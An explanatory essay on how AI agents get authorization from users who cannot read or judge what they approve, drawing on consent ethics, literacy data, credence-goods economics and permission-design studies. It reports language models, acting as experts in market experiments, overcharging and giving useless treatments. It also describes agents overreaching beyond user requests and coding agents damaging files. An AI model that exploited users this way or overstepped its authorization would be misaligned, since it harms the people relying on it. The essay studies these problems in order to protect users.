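# How AI agents should obtain authorization from users who cannot check what they sign

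## What authorization is, and who cannot check it

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill, sending a message, deleting a file or signing up for a service. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent acts on the user's behalf, so it needs the user's permission. It usually gets permission by describing what it is about to do and waiting for a yes. That works when the user can judge the description. Many users cannot, because they have trouble reading or do not know the language of the document, and nearly everyone knows too little about some field to judge a description in it.

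*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates a rapid change in what agents can do for consumers to late 2025. Before then, agents could search the web but could not do most of the errands people wanted done. Now an agent can use a browser in which the user has already logged in, and so reach much of what the user could reach by hand. The uses the paper foresees include comparing prices, negotiating terms, disputing unfair charges and managing subscriptions. The paper argues for wider access for agents, so its account of the benefits should be read with some caution, but its technical point holds. Whether an agent can take out a loan depends less and less on its skill and more on whether anyone has permitted the loan.

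The user usually gives permission through an approval prompt, a message in which the agent asks them to allow or deny an action. The agent's model proposes a next step, such as submitting a payment form. Before the step runs, the program that hosts the model checks it against rules set in advance. Each rule is a standing permission that covers a whole kind of action and allows it, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. For example, a user might let an agent read email freely, make it ask before sending any, and forbid it to delete any. If the rule requires asking, the program halts the agent and shows or speaks the prompt. The step runs if the user allows it; otherwise, the task ends or the agent looks for another way.

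One request can set off many such steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to book a restaurant table. It passes the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it moves on to another, but the first restaurant still has the address. The paper reports the judgement of thirty experts who met for three days in Valencia, and it contains no measurements. The example is still persuasive, because someone who agreed to "book a table" probably never pictured that disclosure.

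### Authorization, instruction and acceptance

Authorization is a user's permission for an agent to take a specified action or kind of action. For example, a user can authorize a loan by telling the agent, "Borrow 200 dollars from this lender, at this fee, until this date." "Find me a loan" is an instruction that sets a goal and permits the searching it requires, but leaves the lender, the price and the repayment date open. An agent that signs a loan contract based only on that instruction commits overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

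In agency law, the common law on people who act for others, an agent acts with authority when they stay within the scope granted by the principal (the person they act for). An agent who goes outside that scope breaches their duty to the principal. Pattison and colleagues apply the same test to software. Under this test, an AI agent that used a customer's access to gather training data for its developer would wrong the customer.

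The scope of an authorization depends on how the user understood the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one party agreeing to another's doing something "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to an examination for cancer has agreed to be touched only for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a borrower who agrees to "a loan for a month" has not agreed to a loan that can run for four months, even if a single contract covers both.

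Accepting terms is also different from authorization, though people confuse the two more easily. When a user or her agent ticks a box, the other company gets a contract it can point to. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, draw the relevant distinction for hospitals. "Informed consent" can mean an autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. It can also mean an approval that satisfies the institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. A fifteen-year-old may understand an operation and authorize it, but the hospital may have to refuse her signature because of her age. An adult may satisfy every rule by signing a form without reading it.

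Digital records do not close this gap. Even a mandate, a signed digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay, can prove that the user said yes without proving that they knew what they were agreeing to.

Professionals drift towards the easier meaning. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26% of American physicians connected informed consent with patients giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining the condition and the recommended plan. Designers of AI agents could make the same mistake and treat a well-written prompt to the user as the user's permission.

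Beauchamp and Faden add that the person must understand that she is giving an authorization. This condition matters a good deal for agents that talk. In a clinic, the form and the pen make it fairly clear that she is authorizing something. In a spoken conversation with an agent, "yes, fine" may mean that the user has heard, that she would like more detail, or that the agent may now commit her money.

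### What makes a consent valid

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what consent requires. The systematic review *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* lists five elements of consent.

- Voluntariness means that nobody coerces the person or presses them into the decision. A tenant who signs a new lease because the landlord has threatened to cut off the water has not signed voluntarily.
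- Capacity is the ability to take in the information and decide on it. A patient still coming round from an anaesthetic may lack it at noon and have it back by evening.
- Disclosure covers the relevant facts: what will happen and why, the risks, the likely benefits and the alternatives. A surgeon who mentions that tablets might do instead of the operation has disclosed an alternative.
- Understanding requires that the person grasp the facts and see how they bear on their own situation. A volunteer in a drug trial understands the placebo group once she realizes that she may be in it herself.
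- Decision is the choice to go ahead or not. A patient who listens to the whole explanation and says nothing has not yet made one.

If these demands had no limit, no consent could satisfy them. Beauchamp and Faden reject "full disclosure and complete understanding" as a standard nobody could meet, and they also reject a bare signature as too easy. Their standard is material information. A risk is material if a reasonable patient needs to understand it to choose among the alternatives. For a small loan, material information would include the sum due, the due date, and what happens if the borrower misses it, but not the lender's corporate history.

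In practice, the most common gap is between disclosure and understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many trial participants fail to appreciate statistical risks, or the chance of receiving a placebo, even after an explanation in plain terms in their own language. A signature is therefore not evidence of comprehension, which here means what a person can correctly state or apply about the thing they are agreeing to, as measured by questions.

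Philosophers disagree about what follows when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Some hold that these people have not autonomously authorized the intervention, which is therefore illegitimate. Others, including Sreenivasan as well as Miller and Wertheimer, reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a researcher who has explained things properly has done their part and the rest is up to the participant. A third view is that people can validly consent while knowing that they understand poorly, as many sensible people do with mortgage papers.

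The dispute matters less than one might expect for users who cannot check what they sign. The argument from fair opportunity is most persuasive when the patient was given a simple explanation that she could have followed if she had tried. Someone given a contract in a language she does not know has had no such opportunity, so her consent falls short on that view too. The idea that a user can knowingly consent to a deal she only half understands is more promising here, but it requires her to know roughly where her understanding stops. A borrower who has never heard of automatic renewal, for example, will not notice that nobody mentioned it.

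### Who cannot check

The most basic obstacle is that many people cannot read the text they would be signing. In 2024, 88% of people aged 15 and over could read and write, but only 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to UNESCO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). That left 739 million people without basic literacy, two-thirds of them women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. The UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* gives 754 million for the same year, a difference too small to matter here. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used the 739 million figure in September 2026.

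These counts set a very low bar, since a person passes by reading and writing a simple sentence about daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) cautions that the rate does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or read health instructions. Understanding a loan contract is harder than either task.

A better guide to how well people read documents is the adult skills survey run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies and sorted them into six levels. The shares below are the averages in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

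| Literacy level | Share of adults | What they can typically read |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 8.9% | Sentences and short, simple paragraphs |
| Level 1 | 17.1% | A single page with little distracting material |
| Level 2 | 31.4% | Several paragraphs over one long page or a few short ones |
| Level 3 | 30.9% | Dense or lengthy texts, sometimes with conflicting information |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 11.7% | Long, dense, multi-page texts, often with conditions attached |

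So 26% of adults in these countries read at Level 1 or below. Estimating how many could work through a consumer contract takes judgement. The description of Level 4 fits the task best, since contracts are full of conditions ("if the borrower has not repaid by the due date, then..."), and about 12% of adults reach it. That standard is probably too strict, because readers at Level 3 can also cope with long texts. But even if Level 3 is enough, 57% of adults read below it.

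Language is a separate obstacle, and official figures on it are much more limited. In the same survey, people who could not take part because of a language barrier answered a short "doorstep" questionnaire, available in 43 languages. They made up 1.7% of respondents, and 5.3% in Denmark, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*. Of these people, 91% were born in another country, and 31% had a post-secondary education or more. An engineer who arrived last year may read better in her own language than most of her neighbours do in theirs, but be unable to read her lease.

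The 1.7% surely undercounts the people who matter to an agent's designer. It leaves out anyone who speaks the local language well enough to get through an interview but not well enough to follow a contract. In Sweden the figure is zero because interviewers there used interpreters. The survey also leaves out the many countries where people do business in one language and sign papers in another. The categories overlap too, because the OECD estimated the doorstep group's scores from their background, and almost all of those estimates fell at the bottom of the scale. The 26% therefore already includes some people whose only difficulty is the language.

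Other people can read every word and still cannot judge the content. No statistical office counts them, and a count would not mean much, because the group changes with the subject. A cardiologist who needs no explanation of a stent may not understand a pension transfer, while her pension adviser is in the opposite position. Almost everyone belongs to this group in some field, so the problem is wider than the literacy figures suggest. A partial measure exists for digital safety, where the UN Statistics Division reports that 57% of internet users have at least basic skills in the countries that report data.

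A person can face one of these obstacles without another, so they should not be treated as one general lack of ability. According to the OECD's *Do countries face different low skill challenges*, an average of 31% of adults are low-skilled, meaning they are at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. A fifth of this group, or about 6% of all adults, have low literacy but at least medium numeracy.

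### An invented case: the trader's loan

In this invented example, a market trader who speaks Hausa and reads little asks the voice agent on her phone to borrow 200 dollars so that she can buy goods to sell. The agent finds an offer with a contract in English. The lender charges a fee of 20 dollars every 30 days, and the loan renews automatically, up to three times, if she has not repaid it.

If she pays nothing along the way, her debt grows like this:

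| Day | Fees so far | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 dollars | 220 dollars |
| 60, after one renewal | 40 dollars | 240 dollars |
| 90, after two renewals | 60 dollars | 260 dollars |
| 120, after three renewals | 80 dollars | 280 dollars |

The fee is 10% of the loan for each 30 days, or about 122% a year without compounding.

Her request names a sum and a purpose but no lender, fee or date, so the agent has to come back to her before it signs. Nothing suggests that she lacks capacity, and nobody is forcing her. Whatever the lender has disclosed is in English, so her understanding depends on what the agent tells her in Hausa. Suppose it tells her that she can have 200 dollars for a fee of 20, and she says yes. She has then authorized a loan on which she repays 220 dollars, but under the contract the agent is about to accept, she may owe 280. She prices goods all day, so she could very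 likely do the arithmetic in the table herself if someone gave her the figures.

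## Why a yes does not protect a user who cannot check

If the agent reads the trader every row of that table, she will know what the loan can cost her. She still won't know whether another lender would have charged half as much, or whether the agent checked. The agent chose this offer before it asked her anything, and even after she has repaid the loan, she will have no way to tell whether it chose well.

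Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. A car owner whose engine runs again after an expensive repair, for example, cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked. Buyers can judge most other purchases either by inspecting them before paying, as with a coat, or by using them, as with wine.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a garage to explain three frauds that are possible when a customer cannot check what the seller says. Undertreatment is a repair too small for the fault, so the owner pays and the car still does not run. Overtreatment is a repair larger than the fault required, so the car runs but the owner has paid to replace sound parts. Overcharging is billing for more than was done, as when a mechanic makes the right repair but also charges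 for a filter he never changed. An agent that arranges loans could likewise borrow too little to buy the stock, add insurance the trader has no use for, or bill her for comparing twenty lenders after looking at two.

Consent does not seem to prevent overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Presumably nearly all of these patients agreed to their surgery. The difference is what we would expect if patients who can check are overtreated less, but it does not prove overtreatment, because doctors and their families may differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery.

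Like a mechanic, the user's own agent works out what she needs, chooses the remedy, describes it to her and then carries it out. The agent is supposed to be on her side, but its developer may have interests of its own, such as a commission from a lender or lower computing costs when the agent searches less.

### A market with the numbers filled in

The standard theory shows how much a buyer can lose even when she fully understands the rules. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) gives an example in which four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and she does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to her. The expert can see which problem she has and can choose between two treatments. The expensive one costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem.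 A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment. The consumer looks at the prices and either picks an expert or stays out. Picking an expert is the equivalent of a user's yes, because she must then accept whatever treatment he gives and pay what he charges.

With no rules, a selfish expert who has her yes earns most by giving the cheap treatment and charging the price of the expensive one. Consumers foresee this, so they look only at the higher price. Call it *p*. If her problem is small, the consumer ends up with 10 − *p*. If it is big, the treatment fails and she is simply *p* poorer. On average she can expect

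½(10 − *p*) + ½(−*p*) = 5 − *p*.

The consumer gets 1.6 by staying out, so she enters only if *p* is at most 3. Competition pushes the price down to 3 but no lower, because an expert who charged 2 would earn nothing. Every expert therefore charges 3 and gives the cheap treatment, and the consumer's expected payoff is 2.

An honest expert could offer her a much better deal. He would spend 4 on the average patient, so he could charge 5, make the same profit of 1, and leave her with 5. But if she says yes at 5 and her problem turns out to be big, the expert loses 1 if he treats her properly and gains 3 if he does not. She knows this, so she expects 5 − 5 = 0 and stays away. Promising to be honest would not help him, since a dishonest expert would make the same promise.

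If the expert is liable for solving the problem, he can no longer gain by giving a treatment that fails, so the price of 5 becomes safe to accept.

| | No rules | Liability for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Price charged | 3 | 5 |
| Consumer with a small problem gets | 7 | 5 |
| Consumer with a big problem gets | −3 | 5 |
| Consumer's average | 2 | 5 |
| Expert's average profit per consumer | 1 | 1 |

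Every consumer in both columns agrees freely and correctly understands how the market works. A rule about what happens after she agrees more than doubles her expected gain. The top row also shows that judging an offer by its price can mislead, because the worse market has the lower price. The consumer with a small problem and no protection gains the most in the table, 7, from an expert who would have cheated her if her problem had been big.

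In this game, the customer and the expert meet only once. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a customer who can come back, which makes undertreatment more attractive to a dishonest expert. He recommends a fix that he knows will fail, and she readily agrees because it is cheap. When it fails, she returns to him because finding someone new takes more effort, and he sells her the treatment she needed in the first place. In this model, customers can also end up worse off as the share of honest experts grows, because they become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that trust. The paper offers theory without data, but the pattern is easy to imagine with agents. For example, a user who approves a small subscription without much thought may find a month later that only the larger one does what she wanted.

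### Seeing the work, and knowing whether it was needed

In theory, another remedy is what economists call verifiability. The consumer can see which treatment she received, so the expert has to charge for that one. Competition should then lead experts to charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Because they earn 1 on either, they have no reason to give the wrong one, and the consumer again expects 5.

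Dulleck and colleagues tested both remedies on 936 students, who played almost the same game for money in groups of four sellers and four buyers over sixteen rounds. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that players achieved when buyers could not recognize sellers from earlier rounds.

| Rule | Each buyer meets one seller | Buyers choose among four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 13% |
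| Verifiability | 16% | 34% |
| Liability | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 81% | 88% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted. Verifiability had no effect when each buyer met one seller, but it did better under competition. So Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, read the same data as a clear success for verifiability, while Dulleck and colleagues concluded that its effect was minor at best. Dulleck and colleagues seem right, because sellers in the competitive market still undertreated 53% of the big problems.

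Sellers set prices that made undertreatment more profitable. When each buyer met one seller and could see the treatment, the most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices would have split the gains equally if the seller had been honest, but he earned 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. About 95% of the prices in that market favoured undertreatment. A buyer with a big problem who received the cheap treatment still had the problem, even though she could confirm which treatment she had received and that she had paid the correct price for it.

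Two of the three economists had suggested that a mechanic could prove his honesty by leaving the replaced parts in the boot of the car. They withdrew the idea after the experiment. The old parts prove that the mechanic replaced them, but not that they were worn out. An agent's activity log has the same weakness. It can show the trader which lender the agent contacted and which terms it accepted, which will matter in a dispute. But she would need to know the loan market to judge whether the choice was good.

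The buyers learned slowly from experience. After a treatment that worked, 57% of them bought again in the next round, compared with 32% after one that failed. But a buyer with a small problem learned nothing about her seller, because the cheap treatment cured her whether or not the seller was honest. Without liability, buyers who met one seller at a time earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by always refusing to buy.

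Even with no rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all sixteen rounds, but buyers could not identify them in advance. Liability also has limits outside the laboratory, because someone has to establish whether the service worked. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court cannot measure a patient's pain, and that results often depend on what the patient does. A user can easily show that an agent booked the wrong flight, but may not know for twenty years whether it chose the right pension.

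### Language models as the experts

Erlei put a language model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the expert's place. The consumers were Americans recruited online who played for real money. Erlei told the model to maximize the earnings of the person it played for and told it that its choices affected real people. With no rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Among human experts in the same game, only 15 to 20% overcharged, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four possible customers.

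With no rules, consumers were somewhat wary of the AI. Only 44 to 50% approached it, depending on what data Erlei had given it, while 66% approached a human expert. Under liability, the share was about 78% for both.

That wariness did not protect the people who said yes. In its basic version the model charged 5, so a consumer who accepted could expect to earn 5 − 5 = 0. The four consumers in a market earned 3.58 in total, nearly all of which went to those who refused. They would have earned 6.4 if all four had refused. In the human market the consumers earned 7.4 and the experts 3.2, while the AI experts earned 5.19. Erlei then gave the model 300 records of how people had chosen among human experts. The model raised its price to 7, about as many consumers said yes, and their earnings fell slightly below zero.

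Liability stopped the useless treatments but did not determine who kept the gains. In two of the three versions, the AI experts earned more than twice as much as liable human experts, and consumers earned about a quarter less.

These results show how a language model plays a game about money, which differs from how an assistant treats a customer. The prompt also told the model to stay in character, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. But a newer model did not behave better. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, as both expert and consumer over sixteen rounds. With no rules and no stated objective, the AI experts chose to undertreat at least 87% of big problems. The share fell to between 2 and 6% when the researchers told them to care about fairness or about the joint payoff.

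The AI consumers' behavior is more worrying for anyone who hopes a user's agent will protect her from a seller's agent. They looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. In one set of markets with selfish experts, four AI consumers earned 55 over the whole game, when they would have earned 102 by staying out. In Erlei's earlier simulations, Claude made the opposite mistake as a consumer. It refused every offer without liability, including those from experts who would have been honest.

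### Telling the buyer what the expert wants

If instructions change the model's behaviour this much, it may help to tell consumers what the instructions are. Erlei tested this by letting human experts hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most did. Each expert played under two conditions. In one, they could choose the model's objective. In the other, the only model available maximized their own earnings. Only some consumers saw the objective. With no rules, the results were as follows.

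| Objective | Shown to consumers? | Consumers who said yes | Average earnings per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56% | 2.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 70% | 1.2 |

When experts could choose their model, disclosing its objective moved consumers towards models that took their interests into account. The share who picked an expert with a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%. When the model was always selfish, disclosure helped mainly by leading people to avoid it. Hiding the objective led more consumers to agree but lowered their earnings, so a company that measured its service by the share of users who said yes would have preferred the version that was worst for them.

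The disclosures in this experiment were true, and the experts did not know that consumers might see them. A company that knew consumers might see its disclosure would have a strong incentive to say its agent works for the user, regardless of how it had trained the agent. Erlei accepts this and argues that disclosure needs a regulator's backing.

Forcing an expert to be honest may not be enough to protect the client. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) analyses a single expert who sets his own prices and whom a monitor sometimes forces to report his diagnosis truthfully. More monitoring generally does not benefit the client, because the expert raises his prices and keeps the gain. Erlei's consumers could choose among four experts, but a user with one agent on her phone is closer to the client in Hu and Lei's theory, unless she can easily switch.

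### Satisfied users of a weaker agent

An agent can also serve its user badly because it is less capable, even if it isn't trying to profit from her. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment on this. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then spent a week posting items, haggling and closing deals on the office chat system. Each employee had a budget of 100 dollars.

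Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. People carried out the deals from only one copy, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. The agents in that copy struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know that they might get the smaller model.

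Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so users could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

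The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

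The evidence for the price gaps is stronger than the evidence that nobody noticed them. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and an average fairness rating of 4 can include deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues for small sums, and nobody was bound by a deal that Haiku made.

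The agents also acted without an approval step, and Anthropic says agents in the real world should not work that way. Asking users first would have prevented some mistakes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would have spotted at once. But the bike's owner could have fully understood an offer of 38 dollars and approved it, because nothing in it showed that another agent could get 65.

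### What the agent stands to gain

When users cannot judge an agent's work, a high approval rate or a good rating is weak evidence that the agent serves them well. Users may approve because the proposals are good, or because they have no grounds for refusing. To find out which, someone has to compare the result with the alternatives the user had, such as the other loans the trader could have taken that day.

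Protection also has to come from the financial incentives of the agent's developer. Suppose the trader's lender charges a fee of 20 dollars a month on a 200-dollar loan and pays the developer 8 dollars for each signed contract. A nearby savings cooperative would lend her the same amount for 10 dollars a month, but it pays no commission. The agent proposes the first loan, explains it in good Hausa with every figure correct, and she says yes. If the developer had to refund whatever she pays above the best offer available to her, it would lose money by steering her to the more expensive lender. Even if she repaid after one month, it would earn 8 dollars and refund 10.

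Such a refund works only if someone can find the better offer afterwards and the law holds the developer responsible for the agent's choice. Training that rewards good results rather than approvals would also encourage the agent to find the trader a cheaper loan. Neither measure would make a weak agent a better negotiator, and neither could replace the trader's own decision, because only she knows whether she wants to be in debt this month.

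## Choosing which actions to ask about, and when

The trader's agent must ask her before it borrows, but it can take most other steps without her. To find the loan, it may open a dozen lenders' websites, read their terms, compare fees and fill in forms. If it asks permission each time, she will spend the morning answering her phone, and she may have stopped listening by the time the agent reaches the contract.

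Designers have three main ways to decide which actions require the user's approval. The agent can ask about every action. An AI model can review each action as it comes up, let the harmless ones through and refer the rest to the user. Or the user can set standing permissions in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "ask me before spending money".

### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

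All three designs work better if the designer can tell a harmless action from a dangerous one. Four questions do most of this sorting.

| Question | Little reason to ask | Strong reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Adding a calendar entry | Permanently deleting a file |
| Does it cost money? | Comparing fares | Buying a ticket |
| Does it affect other people? | Drafting a message | Sending it |
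| Does it expose sensitive data? | Reading a bus timetable | Reading bank records |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. It also recommends that agents ask when they are unsure what the user meant, and that actions new to the agent get more scrutiny than routine ones.

Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on who they are. Most customers can cancel a subscription during a free trial, but they have to know they have one and find their way through the cancellation page. For a user who reads little, many actions that a designer would call reversible are permanent in practice.

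People's wishes seem to follow these distinctions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Emailing a professor scored 4.65, and the other tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85. Checking that an assignment was ready to submit scored lowest, although the researchers considered it the highest-stakes task. In that task, the agent only named a file, which the student could inspect before handing it in, whereas the email went to the professor without a preview. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the study cannot show whether students cared more about permanence or about another person seeing the result.

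### An experiment with the three designs

Users who want to be asked about an action are not necessarily protected by being asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how much protection each design gives. In August 2026, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through one day of errands around a trip. The agent attempted 18 actions. The errands required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

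Each participant used one design.

- **Approval of every action.** These 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** For these 44 people, a language model had compared each action with the user's task in advance. It let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules.** These 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

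| | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules took 13 seconds less than requiring approval for every action, but this difference could also be due to chance. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs.

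The model referred every case of overreach to the user, and users approved 46% of them. The next table shows how often people approved each one when prompted.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
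| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

If users should have denied all seven actions, the bottom row is the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of actions users should have denied that they approved. That assumption is a little harsh, because someone who hears "Shall I call the airport?" may decide the call is a good idea, and her yes then authorizes it. But leaving out the airport call only lowers the three rates to 32%, 40% and 61%.

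Participants' earlier answers are also direct evidence that many approvals went against what they wanted. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote rules had answered "never" and later received a prompt for such an action. They approved it in 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but 43% is a high rate of reversal within about ten minutes.

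An agent's developer would see none of this in a log of approvals. The people who approved every action gave about 448 approvals. About 352 were for actions their tasks required, and the other 96, or roughly 21%, were for actions they had never requested (overreach).

That proportion is surely higher than in ordinary use, because 39% of the actions in the experiment were overreach. If only 1 action in 100 were overreach and people answered at the same rates, they would approve about 94% of all prompts, and about 4 in 1,000 of those approvals would be for overreach.

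### Why the users' own rules did worse

People who wrote rules seldom used them to allow or forbid an action outright. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, they were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions they faced, and they approved 133 of those 199 (66.8%). Their "allow" rules let through another 15.

The extra overreach came from how people answered the prompts. Choosing "ask" would have done little harm if they had answered as carefully as the group that was asked about every action. At that group's approval rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 80 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. With the 15 that were approved automatically, 39% of the overreach would have gone ahead, about the same as with no rules.

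It is unclear why they said yes so often. Wary people may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That cannot fully explain it, because 60% of all overreach went ahead under the rules, even counting what "never" blocked, compared with 40% when every action needed approval. People who have just written rules may also assume that whatever reaches them has already passed a check, but this is a guess, because Yan did not collect their reasons.

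"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach but also 11 actions that the task required. Broad categories were not the only reason participants chose "ask". In 22 cases, a participant had given the same firm answer, "allow" or "never", to both earlier questions about a category, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them.

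Narrower rules would probably help. Under the rule "Rides up to 40 dollars are fine, but ask about any other spending", the agent would have booked the ride without a prompt. To prevent overreach without a prompt, however, a rule has to forbid an action outright, and people will write such rules only for things they are sure they do not want. The trader could easily say "never borrow more than 200 dollars" or "never send money to anyone I haven't named". She knows exactly what these rules mean, and they still apply when she is busy with a customer.

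The experiment has several limits. Yan assigned people to designs at random at first, then recruited extra participants only for the rules design. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gap between rules and approval of every action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The day was simulated, so nobody could lose money or send a real message. All the participants were US residents who used English, and presumably they could read the prompts, which described each action in plain words. People who cannot read a prompt would probably do worse, but the experiment did not measure by how much. Participants reported about the same sense of control under all three designs, so the experiment also gives no evidence that people feel unsafe when they are unsafe.

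### Prompt fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. People who use agents at work may answer hundreds in a day, and their attention declines as they answer more of them, an effect called prompt fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of it among these studies. The company paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks with Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model reviewing the same commands blocked 89% of them.

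Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was moving customers to model review. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, but unless every tester saw the same number of prompts, some of it could reflect a difference between careful and fast testers.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the experiment with the swapped command is much better evidence. A high approval rate on its own shows very little, because attentive people would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Yan's figures imply an approval rate of about 94% when 1 action in 100 is overreach.

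Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is a problem for any agent that learns standing permissions from a user's habits. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule that allows them all. If the later approvals came from tiredness, the rule would turn inattentive approvals into a standing permission. Asking the user to confirm the rule helps only if she pays more attention to that question than to the earlier ones.

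Some users get so tired of approval prompts that they turn them off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody files one when things go well.

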